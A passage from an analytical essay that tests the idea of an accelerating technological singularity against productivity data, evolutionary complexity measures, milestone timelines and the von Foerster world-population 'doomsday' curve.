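|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | Peak in the 1950s, then 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Failed |
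| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Slow rise | Passed |
| Hidden gains from computers in other industries | No broad acceleration | Failed |

In the last test, industries that use computers showed no unexplained rise in productivity. They should have shown one if official statistics missed most of the improvement in digital products, as people in Silicon Valley often complain.

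Nordhaus then extended the two trends that had passed his tests. In his simulation, growth exceeds 20 percent a year once capital receives about 80 percent of income. At the rate of change since 2000, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to become equally dominant. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

### The same tests during the AI boom

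The newest productivity figures strengthen the case for acceleration only slightly. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent in 2025, just under its long-run average of 2 percent, according to an estimate in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Estimates for a single year are uncertain, and Ma (2026) reported the more hopeful view that a take-off had begun. On that view, productivity follows a "J-curve" in which companies first pay for equipment and reorganisation, which hides the early gains, and benefit later. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found little sign of these benefits so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge AI's effect on total productivity growth to be small and think the recent pickup probably has older causes. They also note that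 most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reported in September that workers' share had fallen to that level, so Nordhaus's test of the capital share still gives a positive result. But the decline started before the AI boom, so something other than AI must have caused much of it. Nordhaus had the same difficulty in 2017, when he admitted that nobody understood well why capital's share was rising.

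Spending on data centres should raise both the ratio of capital to output and the share of information capital. It also raises the growth figures directly, because construction and equipment count towards output when companies buy them, whether or not they later raise productivity. The Nightly cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard University that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025.

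The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows indicators inspired by Nordhaus's list and scores them by fixed rules. Its researchers warn that positive signs would be consistent with an approaching explosion in growth but would not prove one. Kurzweil acknowledged in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, which he called a great economic mystery. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics revisited* quotes the passage.

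### Why growth could still speed up

Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom on research productivity, argues that past data may mislead. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he describes production as a chain of tasks that must all be done, so the slowest ones, the "weak links", limit total output. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, semiconductors and the internet. Each of these automated some tasks and left people to do the rest.

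Suppose a product requires 100 tasks that each take a worker one hour. If machines take over 50 of them at no cost, the worker finishes in half the time and output doubles. Automating 90 tasks raises output tenfold, and automating 99 raises it a hundredfold. If machines take over one task a year, output grows by 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the fiftieth, 10 percent in the ninetieth and 100 percent in the ninety-ninth. Growth looks ordinary for most of the century and then rises sharply, even though the pace of automation stays constant.

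Nordhaus made a similar point about aircraft. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot raises it without limit. His tests measure how easily machines replaced people when they could do only some of the work. If AI can do nearly all of it, the elasticities of the past century are a poor guide to the next few decades, and the failed tests are much weaker evidence.

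The same arithmetic also supports the sceptics. Output has a ceiling as long as a few necessary tasks still need people, however good machines become at everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026) emphasise this point in *Past Automation and Future AI: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*. Jones thinks that automating almost all the weak links could lift growth above 5 percent a year, but he expects the effects to take decades.

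*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three paths for the American economy to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth. In the extreme one, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. These are scenarios rather than forecasts. They come from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, where Jones has worked since mid-2026 while on leave from Stanford.

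The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they don't expect economic growth to rise as fast. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider annual growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. Technologists commonly predict much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mentioned 10 to 15 percent, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 percent or higher. Even 4.5 percent would be a historic change, because the economy would double in 16 years instead of the 35 it takes at 2 percent.

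## Whether technology continues biological evolution

The economic figures go back a century or two and show little acceleration so far. Kurzweil still expects acceleration because he believes that progress has been speeding up since the first living cells. In 2001 he wrote that technology grew out of biological evolution and is "a continuation of" it. If he is right, four billion years of evolution are evidence about the coming decades, and a temporary slowdown in chip improvement or productivity growth hardly matters.

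### Order as fitness for a purpose

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives examples from biology of how the tools from one stage speed up the next. DNA gave life a protected record of its designs, which new experiments could build on. Once the basic animal body plans existed, organs such as the brain could evolve more quickly. Eventually a species that could reason and had thumbs began to make tools, and genetic change was too slow to keep up. He holds that the "order" of the information in the process increases exponentially throughout.

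He defines order as how well information fits a purpose. The sequence 010101 is regular but carries almost no information, since anyone can predict the next digit. A recording of radiation from space carries a lot of information, but doubling its length adds more information without adding order. The purpose is survival for living things and profit for a program that trades shares.

The trading program's order therefore has a unit, but it is hard to find one for organisms. If their purpose is survival, bacteria fit it at least as well as mammals do, since they have lasted more than three billion years. The closest thing to a measure is the extinction rate. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen found that groups of related species were about as likely to die out after a long history as after a short one, as if their rivals and parasites had improved as fast as they had. In 1982 David Raup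 and Jack Sepkoski found that the normal extinction rate of marine animal families had roughly halved since the Cambrian period, some 500 million years ago, and they thought better adaptation might explain it. Even if it does, that is a very slow improvement.

Kurzweil adds that simplification can increase order, as when one theory replaces several, and that asteroid impacts eventually increased order too. If so, neither a species that grows simpler nor a mass extinction counts against the law, and fossils provide little test of it. There is also no scale for comparing how well a bacterium and a microchip fit their purposes, so it is unclear what an exponential rise in order from one to the other would mean.

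### Stages that open the way to others

Biologists recognise a few events that changed how evolution itself works. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight "major transitions": molecules enclosed in compartments, genes joined in chromosomes, DNA and proteins in place of RNA, complex (eukaryotic) cells, sex, multicellular bodies, colonies with sterile castes, and human language. They defined these mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025). After many of the transitions, units that had reproduced alone could reproduce only as parts of something larger, as happened to the bacteria that became mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy.

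Later biologists wanted a single criterion for the list, the emergence of a new kind of individual. Language doesn't meet it because people who talk still reproduce separately, which weakens the apparent progression from molecules through language to technology. Colonies of the Portuguese man o' war do meet the criterion, though they have nothing to do with human origins. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also wrote that theory gives no reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time.

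In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla argued that every new artefact descends from earlier ones. Joseph Henry's electric motor of 1831 had a rocking beam like a steam engine's, and the first barbed wire imitated thorn hedges. Basalla did not think this continuity amounted to progress, and he wanted historians to give up the idea of progress. The economist Brian Arthur emphasised recombination in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). A jet engine, for example, combines compressors, turbines and burners that engineers already had, and can itself become part of another technology.

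Arthur tested the idea with Wolfgang Polak in a computer simulation. It started with one simple logic gate, wired parts together at random, and kept any circuit that met one of a list of needs. Each circuit it kept could then be used as a part in later ones. After about 250,000 steps, several runs had produced a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers, although there are more than 10^177,000 possible circuits with the same number of inputs and outputs. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the complex circuits did not appear.

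Richard Lenski and colleagues obtained a very similar result in 2003 with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with random errors. When the researchers gave programs extra running time for performing simple logical operations, 23 of 50 populations evolved the most complex operation. When they rewarded only the most complex operation, none of 50 populations did.

These experiments are good evidence that earlier inventions make later ones reachable, both in circuits and in self-copying programs. They don't show that the process keeps accelerating, because in both cases the researchers supplied the list of goals, and progress would have ended once those goals were met.

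### Genome size as a clock

A few researchers have tried to measure the growth of biological complexity directly. Total DNA is a poor measure, because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than humans. Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, counted only DNA that has a function and does not repeat other DNA. The table gives his five data points and the implied doubling time between consecutive points.

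| Group | Billion years ago | Functional DNA (base pairs) | Doubling time since previous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and similar cells | 3.5 | 500,000 | – |
| Complex cells | 2.05 | 2.9 million | 570 million years |
| Worms | 1 | 73 million | 230 million years |
| Fish | 0.5 | 133 million | 570 million years |
| Mammals | 0.125 | 480 million | 200 million years |

Sharov's straight-line fit on a logarithmic plot rises 7.8-fold per billion years, doubling about every 340 million years. The individual doubling times vary widely around that figure and do not shorten steadily, although Kurzweil's law requires them to.

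Extended backwards, the line reaches a single base pair 9.7 billion years ago, about five billion years before the Earth formed. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, accept this date, give or take 2.5 billion years, and conclude that bacterial spores brought life here from another star system. If life instead began on Earth with something as simple as one base pair, genomes must have doubled about 19 times in their first billion years, or once every 53 million years. Their growth would then have slowed at least sixfold, contrary to the idea of accelerating returns.

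The journal printed its reviewers' objections with the 2006 paper. Eugene Koonin saw no evidence that the largest bacterial genomes had grown during the long period when bacteria and similar cells were the only life. Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov used, compared the extrapolation to using his own marathon times to predict when he would break the sound barrier. He also thought that life must have begun with a genome of some minimum size, in which case the line does not extend back to one base pair. Sharov's two oldest data points are also doubtful because he took them from the smallest genomes known today, which belong to parasites that may have lost DNA.

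Errors in the dates also flatten a fitted line, which pushes its starting point further into the past. In *Earth before life*, Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014) assumed a typical dating error of 500 million years and corrected for it by making the slope 14 percent steeper. Their best estimate of the starting point was still about 8.5 billion years ago, but the 95 percent range now included the age of the Earth.

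Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, repeated the extrapolation with seven features, including gene number, cell mass and the energy needed to build a cell, and dated the origin of life to an average of 8.6 billion years ago. Larger cells tend to have more genes and need more energy, so the agreement between these features is weaker evidence than it appears. The ancient date also depends on Juckett's assumption that complexity grew at the same rate before the first cells as after them.

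Genome size barely distinguishes a mouse from a human, so it is least useful for the stage that matters most to Kurzweil's argument. Sharov and Gordon therefore switch to other measures. Brain size in human ancestors doubled about every 3 million years, the number of Chinese characters roughly every 800 years, and scientific papers and patents every 15 to 25 years. They give each series a constant doubling time, so the acceleration appears only where they switch from one series to the next. Different measures would give a different curve. For example, the Latin alphabet has gained only three letters in two thousand years, so using it instead of Chinese characters would show much slower growth.

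Sharov and Gordon do not share Kurzweil's conclusion. They expect the complexity of civilisation to keep doubling about every 20 years, without machines replacing people. They reasoned partly that computing had become a cheap commodity and would no longer limit progress. That is hard to defend now that technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

### A random walk with a floor

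Stephen Jay Gould accepted that the most complex organisms have become more complex over time, but denied that evolution favours complexity. In *Full House* (1996), he pointed out that nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live, and that life began close to this limit. Lineages that changed at random could therefore spread only towards greater complexity.

Suppose the complexity of each lineage moves up or down by one unit at every step, with equal probability, and cannot fall below a floor. The average lineage is about 8 units above the floor after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. Among a million lineages, the most complex will be nearly 500 units above the floor after 10,000 steps. An observer who looked only at the most complex lineages would see steady progress, although no step favoured complexity. Most lineages would remain much nearer the floor, just as most living things are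 still bacteria.

This kind of growth slows down. The average lineage needs four times as many steps to double its distance from the floor. But the record for complexity can rise exponentially if each step multiplies complexity by a random factor and the number of lineages keeps growing exponentially. So even if Sharov's straight line were accurate, it would not prove that anything drives life towards complexity.

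Daniel McShea proposed distinguishing drift from drive by comparing ancestors with their descendants. If something favours complexity, increases in complexity should outnumber decreases. McShea found no such excess in the backbones of mammals. In 2008, Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues did find a drive in crustaceans, whose limbs had become more specialised in many separate lineages. In other cases, natural selection favours loss. Tapeworms, for example, have no gut because they absorb food their host has already digested.

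Kurzweil can fairly answer the observation that most life is bacterial by saying that his law concerns only the leading edge of evolution, where brains and tools appeared. But if random spreading is enough to produce a leading edge, that edge's existence is not evidence that better methods made evolution faster.

### Design and borrowing

Gould's argument is weak when applied to technology, because engineers set out to improve their machines. Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, and every intermediate form has to survive. Engineers can reject a bad idea on paper, and they could replace the piston engine with the jet without building a series of working hybrids in between.

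Designs also pass between technologies far more freely than genes pass between species. Animal lineages rarely exchange genes once they have separated, but engineers now train neural networks on chips designed for video games. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber drew the tree of culture with branches that grow back together.

Foresight and borrowing do not fully separate technology from biological evolution. Bacteria pass genes between species, mitochondria came from a separate lineage, and inventors try many things that fail. Kurzweil describes both processes in the same terms, treating human ingenuity and changing markets as technology's counterpart to mutation. Still, foresight and borrowing are good reasons to expect technology to advance faster than life did, so the speed of biological evolution is a poor guide to the speed of technology.

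### Hard steps and the pace of evolution

A debate among astronomers and Earth scientists bears more directly on whether evolution sped up. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. He argued that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than stars last, it appears on only a few lucky planets, and tends to do so late in their stars' lives.

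Carter concluded that our evolution included at least one "hard step", which he defined in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as one "against the odds within the allowed time". He first proposed one or two such steps, but later estimates were higher because the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in one or two billion years rather than five.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected date of each step. If a planet stays habitable for a time T and all n hard steps happen, step number m comes on average at

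m × T / (n + 1)

If T is 5.7 billion years and there are four steps, they occur on average 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years after the planet forms, and the last date matches the arrival of humans. The average dates are evenly spaced even if one step is a thousand times less likely than another, because the calculation includes only the rare planets where all four steps happened in time.

The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues calculate an average gap of 840 million years between them, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. Kurzweil's account requires the gaps to shrink. The gaps between his own milestones do shrink, but he chose different events, and the pattern in such lists depends heavily on which events are included.

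Mills and colleagues doubt that any of these steps was improbable. Biologists usually infer that a step was improbable from evidence that it happened only once, but other instances may have left no trace. Three living species of the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about this separate origin. The first group to evolve a trait may also prevent later origins by occupying every available niche or destroying the conditions in which the trait arose. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen.

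Mills and colleagues instead attribute the timing to the environment. People cannot live permanently with much less than about 55 percent of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9 percent of the Earth's history. Open fires need almost 90 percent of today's level. They present this explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

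Watson defends a version of the model with fewer hard steps, and accepts that some steps took a long time to have their full effect. Complex cells existed for more than a billion years before large animals appeared. That period includes the "boring billion", from roughly 1.8 to 0.8 billion years ago, when the fossil record shows little change. Allowing for delays of 1.5 billion years in total, he finds that two or three hard steps fit best, including the origin of humans. Sharov and Gordon would answer that cells can become more complex without leaving a mark on fossils. This is possible, but it is not evidence that evolution was accelerating at the time.

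Telescope observations may help settle the dispute. Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres like ours to be extremely rare on other planets, while the alternative implies that most long-lived planets with life will develop them. Because some lifeless processes also release oxygen, astronomers would need to find it together with a gas such as methane to attribute it to life.

Neither side's account supports the acceleration that Kurzweil's argument requires. The environmental account is consistent with his view that one stage can prepare the next, since photosynthesis produced the oxygen that animals breathe. But oxygen took some two billion years to reach modern levels, and that pace depended largely on slow chemical changes in the Earth's rocks, oceans and air. If Watson is right, the crucial steps happened when they did by luck, so their timing on one planet is little help in predicting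 how soon the next step will come.

### Analogy, mechanism or law

People who say that technology continues evolution may be making an analogy, describing a shared mechanism or stating a law that supports forecasts. The analogy has been useful to historians such as Basalla, who looked for the ancestors of inventions, but it yields no predictions. Evidence from Arthur's circuits and Lenski's digital organisms supports the shared mechanism, in which selection preserves useful parts and later designs reuse them.

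However, processes that share a mechanism can run at different speeds. Natural selection acts on both influenza viruses and horseshoe crabs, but the viruses change noticeably within a year, while the crabs have looked much the same for over a hundred million years. To forecast from his law, Kurzweil would need a common measure of progress in cells and computers, and evidence that progress sped up in both because better tools became available, but he has neither. In chip research, where economists could measure the effect of better tools, each doubling of density took more work than the last.

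His forecast for machines could still be right. AI systems that do research might speed up the development of their successors, regardless of what happened in the Cambrian. That possibility depends on what such systems can do, and equations of self-reinforcing growth can describe it without reference to biology.

Fisher and Severini argue that Kurzweil turns Moore's law, an observation about computer hardware, into a story about the purpose of the universe. In *The Singularity Is Near* he describes growing order as the meaning of technological change, and elsewhere he calls the Singularity our "destiny". An extrapolation can fail if money runs out, a physical limit intervenes or governments decide otherwise, but treating the trend as destiny ignores these conditions. Fisher and Severini see a similar habit in Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who avoids a cosmic purpose but treats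 technology as a force that follows its own inevitable course.

This criticism applies to the claim of certainty, not to Bostrom's more modest view that superhuman machines are likely. Fisher and Severini also warn that believing superhuman AI is inevitable can help bring it about, because companies and governments that expect it will race to build it first. Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling in this way, but only as far as physics allowed.

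## Milestone timelines and world population

Kurzweil measured the pace of change by the time between one milestone and the next, because milestones in biology and technology can all be dated even though the two fields have no common unit of progress. If those gaps have been shrinking since life began, biology and technology could be part of a single acceleration.

### Kurzweil's countdown

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone to the next against the milestone's distance from the present. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points form what he calls "a reasonably straight line". The intervals shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

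He expected the objection that he had picked events to suit his thesis, so he added a plot of fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. All fifteen follow roughly the same line. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist Theodore Modis had merged thirteen lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which also roughly follow that line.

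A line that rises at 45 degrees on these axes means that every gap is the same fraction of the time before the present:

gap = c × (years before present), so log(gap) = log(c) + log(years before present)

If c is one half, two billion years pass between an event four billion years ago and the next event, and fifteen years pass between an event thirty years ago and the next.

This pattern is hyperbolic, though Kurzweil describes it as exponential. The rate of milestones is one divided by the gap between them, so it doubles every time the remaining distance to the present halves, and it becomes infinite at the present. This doesn't match his statement in the 2001 essay that the rate doubles about every decade. If that had always been true, milestones in 1500 would have been a quadrillion times as far apart as in 2000. He adds that the acceleration has sped up, which avoids this result, but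 then the ten-year doubling describes only recent times.

### How to get the line from any list

The same line appears whenever someone picks events that are evenly spread in logarithmic time, with as many between 1,000 and 100 years ago as between a billion and 100 million. Suppose a list has 28 entries, the first four billion years ago and each later one half as far back as the one before:

| Entry | Years before present | Years to next entry |
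|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 billion | 2 billion |
| 11 | 3.9 million | 2 million |
| 21 | 3,800 | 1,900 |
| 27 | 60 | 30 |

This is a perfect "countdown", even though nobody has specified the events. Random errors in the dates would scatter the points, but the line would still be visible. The points also can't stray upwards beyond a certain limit, because the gap between an event and the next one, which has already happened, can't be longer than the time from the first event to the present.

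People choose events this way for ordinary reasons. Recent history is better documented, and its details matter more to us. An author who counts the personal computer and the Web as separate milestones would never separate two Cambrian changes that happened fourteen years apart, and could not, because no fossil dating is that precise.

The even spacing of Modis's milestones is built into his procedure. He collected 302 dates and sorted them into time intervals that grow longer towards the past, choosing the intervals so that each contained one cluster of events, which became a canonical milestone. The 28 milestones run from the Big Bang, about 15 billion years ago, to the internet, five years before 2000, so on average each is about 2.2 times as far back as the next. Any 28 events that started and ended on those two dates would have the same average ratio.

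Sagan's list shows how much the layout of a timeline can affect the choice of events. He compressed the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a second represents about 475 years. His last eleven milestones, from the first dynasties of Sumer and Egypt to the present, are 400 or 500 years apart. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to be reporting what happened in each second of that year. On Kurzweil's plot these events would form a flat line, with no acceleration in five thousand years of civilisation.

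The *Britannica* list also has a long stretch without acceleration. From the first land plants, 420 million years ago, to the mass extinction 66 million years ago, its events are 44 million years apart on average, and the later gaps are longer than the earlier ones. Modis saw a similar stretch in his combined data, where important events arrived at a fairly constant rate for almost 800 million years. The lists therefore contain some information about history, but a pause in acceleration lasting hundreds of millions of years takes up very little room on a plot that covers ten powers of ten.

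The agreement between lists is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil chose the events himself, but not to the charge that all the authors share a preference for recent events. The lists are also not independent. Two of the fifteen are Modis's own, and he acknowledged that the other lists had influenced the first of his.

### The view from 1500 and 1900

If the line comes from the viewpoint of whoever chooses the milestones, people in earlier centuries should have been able to draw a similar line ending in their own time. The table gives milestones that educated Europeans of those centuries might have chosen, along with a modern list.

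| Year of the plot | Milestones (years before) | Gaps in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | Fall of Rome (1,024), first universities (400), mechanical clocks (200), printing (50), Columbus (8) | 624, 200, 150, 42 |
| 1900 | Printing (450), Watt's steam engine (131), public railway (75), telephone (24), X-rays (5) | 319, 56, 51, 19 |
| 2000 | Telephone (124), electronic computer (54), personal computer (24), Web (10) | 70, 30, 14 |

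In every row the gaps shrink towards the date of the plot, and most cover between half and four-fifths of the time then remaining before that date. An observer in 1500 could have concluded that history was about to reach infinite speed. These illustrative lists were chosen to produce this result, but Henry Adams did see such a pattern in the early twentieth century. In 1909 he expected the acceleration to reach its limit in 1921 or, at the latest, in 2025.

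A real acceleration would behave differently, because its end date would not depend on when the observer lived. If history had been heading for a singularity around 2029 all along, a fair list of milestones made in 1500 would have shown gaps of centuries right up to 1500, because the singularity was still more than 500 years away. The milestone plots can't show whether such an acceleration exists, because nobody has a rule for choosing milestones that people in 1500 and 2000 would apply in the same way.

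### Modis's two forecasts

Modis used the same data as Kurzweil but drew the opposite conclusion. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all his milestones were equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the time until the next. His "complexity" is therefore another name for the frequency of milestones, not a separate measurement.

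He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to these values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. The S-curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the exponential. It implied that change had been fastest around 1990 and would slow afterward. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same data can be read as the first half of an S-curve or as a run-up to a singularity. This ambiguity is common in data from before growth nears a ceiling.

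Both curves made predictions that one can now check. The dates here count from 1995, the date of his last milestone:

| Future milestone | Exponential: gap and date | S-curve: gap and date |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13 years, 2008 | 38 years, 2033 |
| Second | 6 years, 2015 | 45 years, 2078 |
| Third | 3 years, 2018 | 69 years, 2147 |

In his 2002 article, Modis counted from 2000 instead, which put the first milestone on the S-curve in 2038. Two decades later, in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he found that none of the three milestones the exponential had predicted by 2018 had appeared. Even if the smartphone, gene editing and the neural networks behind today's chatbots qualify as those three, the exponential also required every later milestone, an infinite number, to arrive within about 25 years, and that period is over however one counts.

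The S-curve also predicted the wrong date. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) now counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023. That is 28 years after the internet, longer than the 13 years predicted by the exponential but shorter than the 38 predicted by the S-curve. He expects the next milestone around 2050, probably a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

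His estimate of the peak has also moved. In 2002 he put the fastest change around 1990. His new fit uses 14 milestones in human history, from the control of fire to AI, and puts it between the internet and AI, or around 2015 by interpolation. The two lists differ, so the comparison is rough, but both peaks fall close to when he was writing, just as Kurzweil's singularity would have seemed close to an observer in 1500. The last three gaps between milestones on the new list are 46, 46 and 28 years, and three gaps are far too few to show that a peak has passed.

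In 2002, Modis also inferred from the symmetry of the S-curve that the universe was about halfway through its life, a conclusion that no list of inventions and fossils can support.

### Singularity dates in the late 2020s

Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, treated the milestones as the hyperbola they resemble. Instead of measuring time back from the present, he let the computer choose the end date that gave the best fit. For the series that Kurzweil took from Modis, the result was

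milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

A second list, compiled independently by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, gave 2027. Both fits look almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation the curve accounts for) of about 0.999.

Korotayev had been sceptical of such lists, but the match persuaded him that the pattern was real. He notes that the two lists hardly agree on which events mattered between the Cambrian explosion and the appearance of modern humans, and he takes this as a sign that they are independent. But if two lists of different events give the same curve, the curve may come from the way people space events rather than from the events themselves. The high R² is also less impressive than it looks, because for events spread evenly over eight powers of ten, R² would still be above 0.99 if the gaps were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

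Nearly all the information about the singularity's date comes from the last few milestones. Moving that date from 2029 to 2059 lengthens the gap between the invention of agriculture and the singularity by about 0.3 percent, and the gap between the first cells and the singularity by almost nothing. But the recent milestones have the weakest support. Of the thirteen lists that Modis combined, only his own and Sagan's reached the twentieth century, and Sagan put all of modern science and technology into one entry.

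Korotayev's formula implies a milestone every 63 years in 1900, every 14 years in 2000 and about once a year now. By this formula, about five milestones should have occurred since 2000, but Modis counts one. Each milestone would be comparable to the discovery of DNA's structure, the transistor and nuclear energy combined. Korotayev does not expect technology to accelerate by several orders of magnitude around 2029, because world population followed almost the same curve and then departed from it.

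### Friday, 13 November 2026

World population is a better test than milestones, because a person counts as one person in any century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of it, from the time of Christ to 1958:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to one that population doubles whenever the time left until late 2026 halves. Von Foerster and his colleagues attributed this to cooperation. Most animals in a crowded environment compete for food, but people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population might grow faster.

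The choice of 13 November was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The formula implied a doubling time of about five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). The table compares the formula with what happened.

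| Mid-year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For three decades the forecast seemed too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation did not start losing accuracy until around 1993.

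A departure from a trend can appear in a quantity's growth rate long before it appears in the level, as happened with world population. Population growth peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s, just after the paper appeared, and is now below 1 percent. The formula required it to keep rising, to 2.7 percent by 1990 and 3.7 percent by 2000. Actual growth fell below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but the total stayed ahead of the curve for almost twenty more years because growth had been so fast in the 1960s. Korotayev accordingly ends the hyperbolic period in the early 1970s.

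The cause was a fall in births, from an average of about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two today. Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but a little unfair to its author. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected some control to stop the growth. The 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to just over two children, through taxes if necessary. Family size has since fallen to about that level, mostly without such a mechanism.

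### One curve or several

Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that, using the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of the singularity to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the end date of the population curve would not depend on the observer, unlike that of the milestone plots.

Newer estimates contradict this. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, studied population from 10,000 BC to 2023. At first it grew exponentially, roughly tripling in three thousand years. Growth then sped up gradually, but the curve that fits the data up to 1700 reaches infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700 the number of people added each year quadrupled, and only from then until about 2000 did population follow a hyperbola like von Foerster's, with a refitted singularity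 in 2030. On these figures, a forecast made in Elizabeth I's time would have missed the date by about 1,100 years. Without the change around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people.

Yakovenko also predicts that world population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion. Population has already reached about 8.3 billion, and the United Nations expects growth to continue until the 2080s. Yakovenko replaced the point where his formula went to infinity with a smooth peak at the same date, so the year of the peak comes from the old hyperbola, not from evidence about births.

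In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a cause for the hyperbolic growth of world population. A population twice as large should have twice as many inventors, and because everyone can use the same idea, its technology should improve twice as fast. Before modern times, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. Population therefore grew in step with technology, and its percentage growth rate rose in proportion to its size. Kremer traced the pattern back a million years.

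Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. When the ice sheets melted more than ten thousand years ago, rising seas separated four regions: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. The larger regions began with more people, so under Kremer's theory they should have advanced faster. By 1500 there were nearly 5 people per square kilometre in Eurasia and Africa, about 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia, and Tasmania had the simplest technology of the four. This order matches the theory, but four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals that people could tame.

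Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that the world economy had instead passed through a few separate stages of exponential growth. Output doubled roughly every 230,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in industrial times. Each stage multiplied the economy a few hundred times before the next began, and each was around a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested another stage within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, but his account fits the sudden change Yakovenko found around 1700 better than a single hyperbola does. The choice between a smooth acceleration and a jump also arises in Nordhaus's record of computing costs, which has a break in the 1940s.

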